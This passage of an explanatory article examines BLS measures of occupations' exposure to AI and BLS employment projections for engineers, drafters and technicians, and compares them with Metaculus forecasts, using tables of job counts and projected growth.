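The five scores use different scales, so BLS converts each into a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations with a lower score. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ones. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 60, 80 and 90 and observed ranks of 50 and 70 has medians of 80 and 60. A clustering algorithm then sorts the occupations into four groups by these two medians. BLS had to estimate 211 of the 4,155 ranks because some sources don't cover every occupation.

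TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" group. The label means an occupation is more exposed than most others, not that AI can do most of its work. If AI improved equally at every occupation's tasks, the rankings would stay the same.

BLS lists other limits. The theoretical sources assume AI no more capable than what was available in mid-2023, and the data on use may reflect early adopters. Most of the sources leave out image and video generation. All five treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, so they can't show whether AI's weakness at one task limits its usefulness for the rest. For an advisor, that task might be persuading a nervous client not to sell when prices fall.

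The five sources are not fully independent. Anthropic's measure also relies on Eloundou and colleagues, since it counts a task only if their ratings indicate that AI could speed it up. An error in how their framework rates a task can therefore affect three of the five sources.

An occupation with high exposure to AI can still add jobs, because employment also depends on how much of the work people want to buy. If demand for human advice rises by a fraction *d* and the amount each advisor can provide rises by a fraction *p*, the number of advisors changes by (1 + *d*)/(1 + *p*) − 1. For example, if demand rises 20 percent and AI lets each advisor do 10 percent more, the number of advisors grows 9 percent. If AI lets each advisor do 18 percent more, the number grows less than 2 percent. A fairly small change in the assumption about AI can therefore turn fast growth into almost none, even though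 the occupation's exposure rating stays the same.

Other occupations in the "very high" group have very different projections. From 2025 to 2035, BLS expects the number of web developers to grow 3.8 percent and the number of customer service representatives to fall 5.3 percent.

The categories also don't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. For advisors, the effect depends partly on who uses the AI. An advisor who drafts retirement plans with Copilot may be able to serve more clients, but a client who asks Copilot for a plan may not need the advisor. BLS cautions that its data on AI use don't directly show whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job, so either conversation could raise the advisor's exposure score.

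## Why did BLS expect AI to cost few engineering jobs?

BLS projected that employment in architecture and engineering occupations would grow 6.8 percent from 2023 to 2033, from 2.64 million to 2.82 million. Machovec and colleagues expected generative AI to help engineers work faster without substantially reducing demand for them. They based this partly on regulation and partly on strong demand for engineering, and the balance varied by field.

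### Regulation in some fields, demand in all of them

Civil engineers plan roads, bridges, water systems and buildings and oversee their construction. AI can account for building codes while an engineer designs a building's mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, which reduces errors and revisions. But government rules require professional engineers to review and approve work done with these tools. BLS projected that the number of civil engineers would grow 6.5 percent, from 341,800 to 363,900.

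Machovec and colleagues add that civil engineers will stay in demand because doing complex calculations and following codes take technical knowledge. This argument is strange because they have just described AI that helps with codes. BLS's job profile *Civil Engineers* lists considering regulations among an engineer's typical duties, so the AI in this example is already doing part of the job.

Aerospace engineers can use generative AI to design aircraft and to predict when the aircraft will need maintenance. BLS projected 6.0 percent job growth for these engineers and 7.9 percent for aerospace engineering and operations technologists and technicians, who run and maintain the equipment used to develop and test aircraft. It expected demand for both groups to stay strong because passenger aircraft must meet federal quality-control rules and because interest in commercial air transportation and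 funding for it would continue.

BLS based its projection for electrical and electronics engineers entirely on demand. Companies had already released generative AI tools for designing chips and circuits, such as Nvidia's ChipNeMo. For computer hardware engineers, the largest expected gain was in finding and fixing errors. BLS still projected that employment would grow 9.1 percent for both electrical and electronics engineers and 7.2 percent for hardware engineers, because power grids need modernizing and electric vehicles and other products need more efficient electronics.

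So BLS projected the fastest growth for the engineers whose jobs it didn't expect regulation to protect. Its case depends more on demand than on the approval rules. As with financial advisors, if AI raises each engineer's output as fast as demand grows, the number of engineers won't grow, even if an engineer still approves every design.

### What does a required signature protect?

States license professional engineers, who can approve designs, sign off on projects and oversee other engineers. According to BLS, civil engineers usually need a license if they provide services directly to the public, but not for an entry-level job. A license generally requires a degree, passing scores on two exams and several years of experience.

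A rule that a professional engineer must approve each design doesn't determine how many other engineers work on it. A firm might have two professional engineers and eight unlicensed ones. If AI halves the time the unlicensed engineers need for each design, four of them can produce as many designs as eight did. The firm could then cut its engineers from ten to six and still have a professional engineer approve every design.

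If customers wanted twice as many designs, the firm could instead keep all eight and might need more professional engineers to check the work. The experience requirement also gives the profession a reason to keep hiring beginners, but any one employer, like any one law firm, can leave the training to others.

The approval rule also doesn't cover all engineering. For example, an engineer who designs chips for a manufacturer usually doesn't provide services directly to the public. Even for civil engineers, the profile doesn't give the number who have a license.

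Civil engineers' jobs are also protected because much of their work happens outside the office, a reason Machovec and colleagues don't mention. Civil engineers visit construction sites, oversee surveys, check that builders follow the design and help solve problems that come up. Software that designs a drainage system can't do most of this.

Federal aircraft rules may protect jobs more directly, because each new product that must be tested creates work. In its utilization factors for 2024–34, BLS raised aerospace technicians' share of jobs in two industries because new products such as drones and small satellites need testing to comply with Federal Aviation Administration rules. But BLS lowered electrical and electronic engineering technicians' share of jobs in four manufacturing industries because of robotics and the automation of tasks such as assembly and testing.

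### What if AI is like earlier software?

Machovec and colleagues conclude that AI's productivity gains in engineering will probably be "in line with" those from software and other technology in earlier decades. If AI only continues the historical trend already built into BLS's model, BLS has no reason to adjust its projections for engineers. The article gives no estimate of the size of the earlier gains or the possible size of the new ones.

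The 2024–34 utilization factors fit this view. Every entry for engineers raises their share because of growing demand. Civil engineers gain from infrastructure projects, electrical engineers from updated electrical systems, electronics engineers from newer telecommunications such as 5G, and aerospace engineers from the government's interest in space. None of these entries mentions AI, although BLS did cite it for similar technical work. It lowered the share of hydrologists in consulting because it expected AI to replace them in some data analysis.

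BLS did expect better software to reduce the share of jobs held by workers who support engineers. It projected that drafters, who turn the designs of engineers and architects into technical drawings, would lose share in three of their four specialties because software speeds up their work. Civil and mechanical engineering technicians would lose share for similar reasons. BLS also expected more automation in manufacturing to lower the share of electro-mechanical technicians and raise the share of mechanical engineers, who design the machines.

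Even if AI is only another generation of design software, it could eliminate jobs for drafters and technicians. The table compares BLS's 2022–32 projections with what had happened by 2025. The 2025 figures for the three engineering groups are sums of BLS's estimates for individual occupations.

| | Jobs, 2022 | Jobs, 2025 | Change, 2022–25 (%) | Projected change, 2022–32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
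| All occupations | 164.5 million | 170.3 million | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| Engineers | 1,736,100 | 1,835,700 | +5.7 | +6.9 |
| Engineering technologists and technicians | 402,100 | 400,600 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| Drafters | 197,300 | 180,300 | −8.6 | −2.2 |

In three years, engineers gained most of the jobs BLS had expected them to gain in ten, while drafters lost about four times as many as it had expected them to lose over the same decade. BLS predicted the direction of both changes correctly but underestimated how quickly the two groups would diverge. Older software and changes in survey methods may explain some of this, so it isn't clear how much AI contributed.

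BLS does expect some support occupations to grow. For 2025–35, it projects 11.9 percent growth for aerospace technicians, compared with 8.3 percent for aerospace engineers. It also projects 5.2 percent growth for architectural and civil drafters, the only drafting specialty whose share it didn't lower in the previous cycle.

The comparison with earlier software is imperfect because drafting software mostly helped people draw what an engineer had already decided. Machovec and colleagues describe AI that helps design aircraft, circuits and plumbing systems, which is the engineer's own work. If AI becomes good at this, engineers could lose jobs as well as drafters and technicians, probably starting with beginners who do the more routine design work.

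### What the case study leaves out

The case study doesn't cover mechanical engineers or industrial engineers, who design production systems, although BLS expects these two occupations to account for about half of all new engineering jobs. From 2025 to 2035, BLS projects 45,400 more industrial engineers and 33,500 more mechanical engineers, out of about 155,000 additional engineers. It expects both occupations to grow because of more automation and more complicated supply chains, which are different reasons from those it gives for the engineers in the case study.

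The case study doesn't include any architects either, despite the name of the group. Architects would have been a useful test of the approval argument because they also need a license to practice independently. BLS projected that their number would grow 4.8 percent from 2022 to 2032, 2.0 percentage points above the average for all occupations. For 2025–35, it projects 4.3 percent, only 0.8 points above average. Over the same cycles, projected growth for civil engineers went from 2.2 points above average to 2.9. The difference may reflect demand for buildings and infrastructure more than AI, but it suggests that a licensing rule doesn't guarantee fast growth.

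The evidence that Machovec and colleagues give for aerospace engineering technicians is about a different occupation, aircraft and avionics mechanics. They describe how generative AI can help these mechanics maintain planes, citing a McKinsey article on airline maintenance, and then give a projection for the technicians, who mostly help develop and test aircraft. BLS counted 11,600 of these technicians in 2025, compared with 140,000 aircraft mechanics.

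Many of the article's sources on engineering are companies that sell AI tools or advise businesses on using them, including IBM, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Siemens and McKinsey. These companies have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do. This bias doesn't weaken BLS's conclusion much, because AI would threaten fewer engineering jobs if it were less useful than they claim. But the article relies on two Siemens posts from 2020 for its claim about demand for electronics in vehicles, and it cites no source for its claim that regulations require professional engineers to approve AI-assisted work.

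### BLS has not become more pessimistic

The next table shows projected growth in four cycles. The 2024–34 figures come from BLS's *Employment by major occupational group* and *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026). The 2025–35 figure for the whole group is approximate because it is calculated from 34 of the group's 36 occupations.

| | 2022–32 (%) | 2023–33 (%) | 2024–34 (%) | 2025–35 (%) |
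|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Civil engineers | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Aerospace engineers | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Computer hardware engineers | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 9.1 |

In the projection cycle that Machovec and colleagues describe, BLS expected the group's employment to grow 2.8 percentage points more than the average. That gap fell to 2.2 points in the next cycle and is now about 3.3. So BLS has become slightly more optimistic about engineering while AI has improved, and its 2026 list of areas with the most AI-related changes does not include engineering.

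AI may be part of the reason BLS is optimistic about engineering jobs. In its August 2026 release, BLS projected that employment in utilities would grow 9.8 percent, faster than in any other sector, partly because AI needs so much electricity. That growth should create work for electrical engineers, whose number BLS expects to rise 9.9 percent.

Electronics engineers are an exception. BLS cut its growth projection for them from 9.1 percent to 6.2 percent and then to 3.7 percent. Their number had already fallen from 110,900 in 2022 to 98,200 in 2025, although BLS had expected growth. So far, BLS's confidence in demand for these engineers has been misplaced, though it isn't clear whether AI contributed to the decline.

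BLS underestimated how fast employment of civil engineers would grow. It counted 380,600 of them in 2025, already more than the 363,900 it had projected for 2033. This is not strong evidence that the approval rule works, because BLS warns that their employment can rise and fall with public funding for projects.

### Forecasters agree about engineers but not lawyers

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's predictions, were less optimistic than BLS's. In June 2026, the forecasts on its Labor Hub were for the number of engineers to rise 3.8 percent, financial specialists to rise 3 percent, and lawyers and law clerks to fall 12.7 percent. These forecasts may cover a different period from BLS's, so the ranking of the occupations is more informative than the exact figures.

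Both BLS and Metaculus expect engineers to do better than lawyers, but BLS projected growth for both, while Metaculus forecasts a steep decline in the number of lawyers. In a comment published with the Metaculus forecast, one forecaster argues that lawyers could be among the first professions to win complete protection from AI because they have so much political influence. The forecast suggests that most of the other forecasters were not convinced.

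A comment on Metaculus makes the same argument about engineers as BLS, that demand for new products and infrastructure could offset the effect of AI. But people also want more software, and Metaculus forecasters expected the number of software developers to fall 4.5 percent. BLS had projected a 17.9 percent rise from 2023 to 2033. If the forecasters are right about developers, strong demand may not protect engineers' jobs once AI is as good at engineering design as at writing code.
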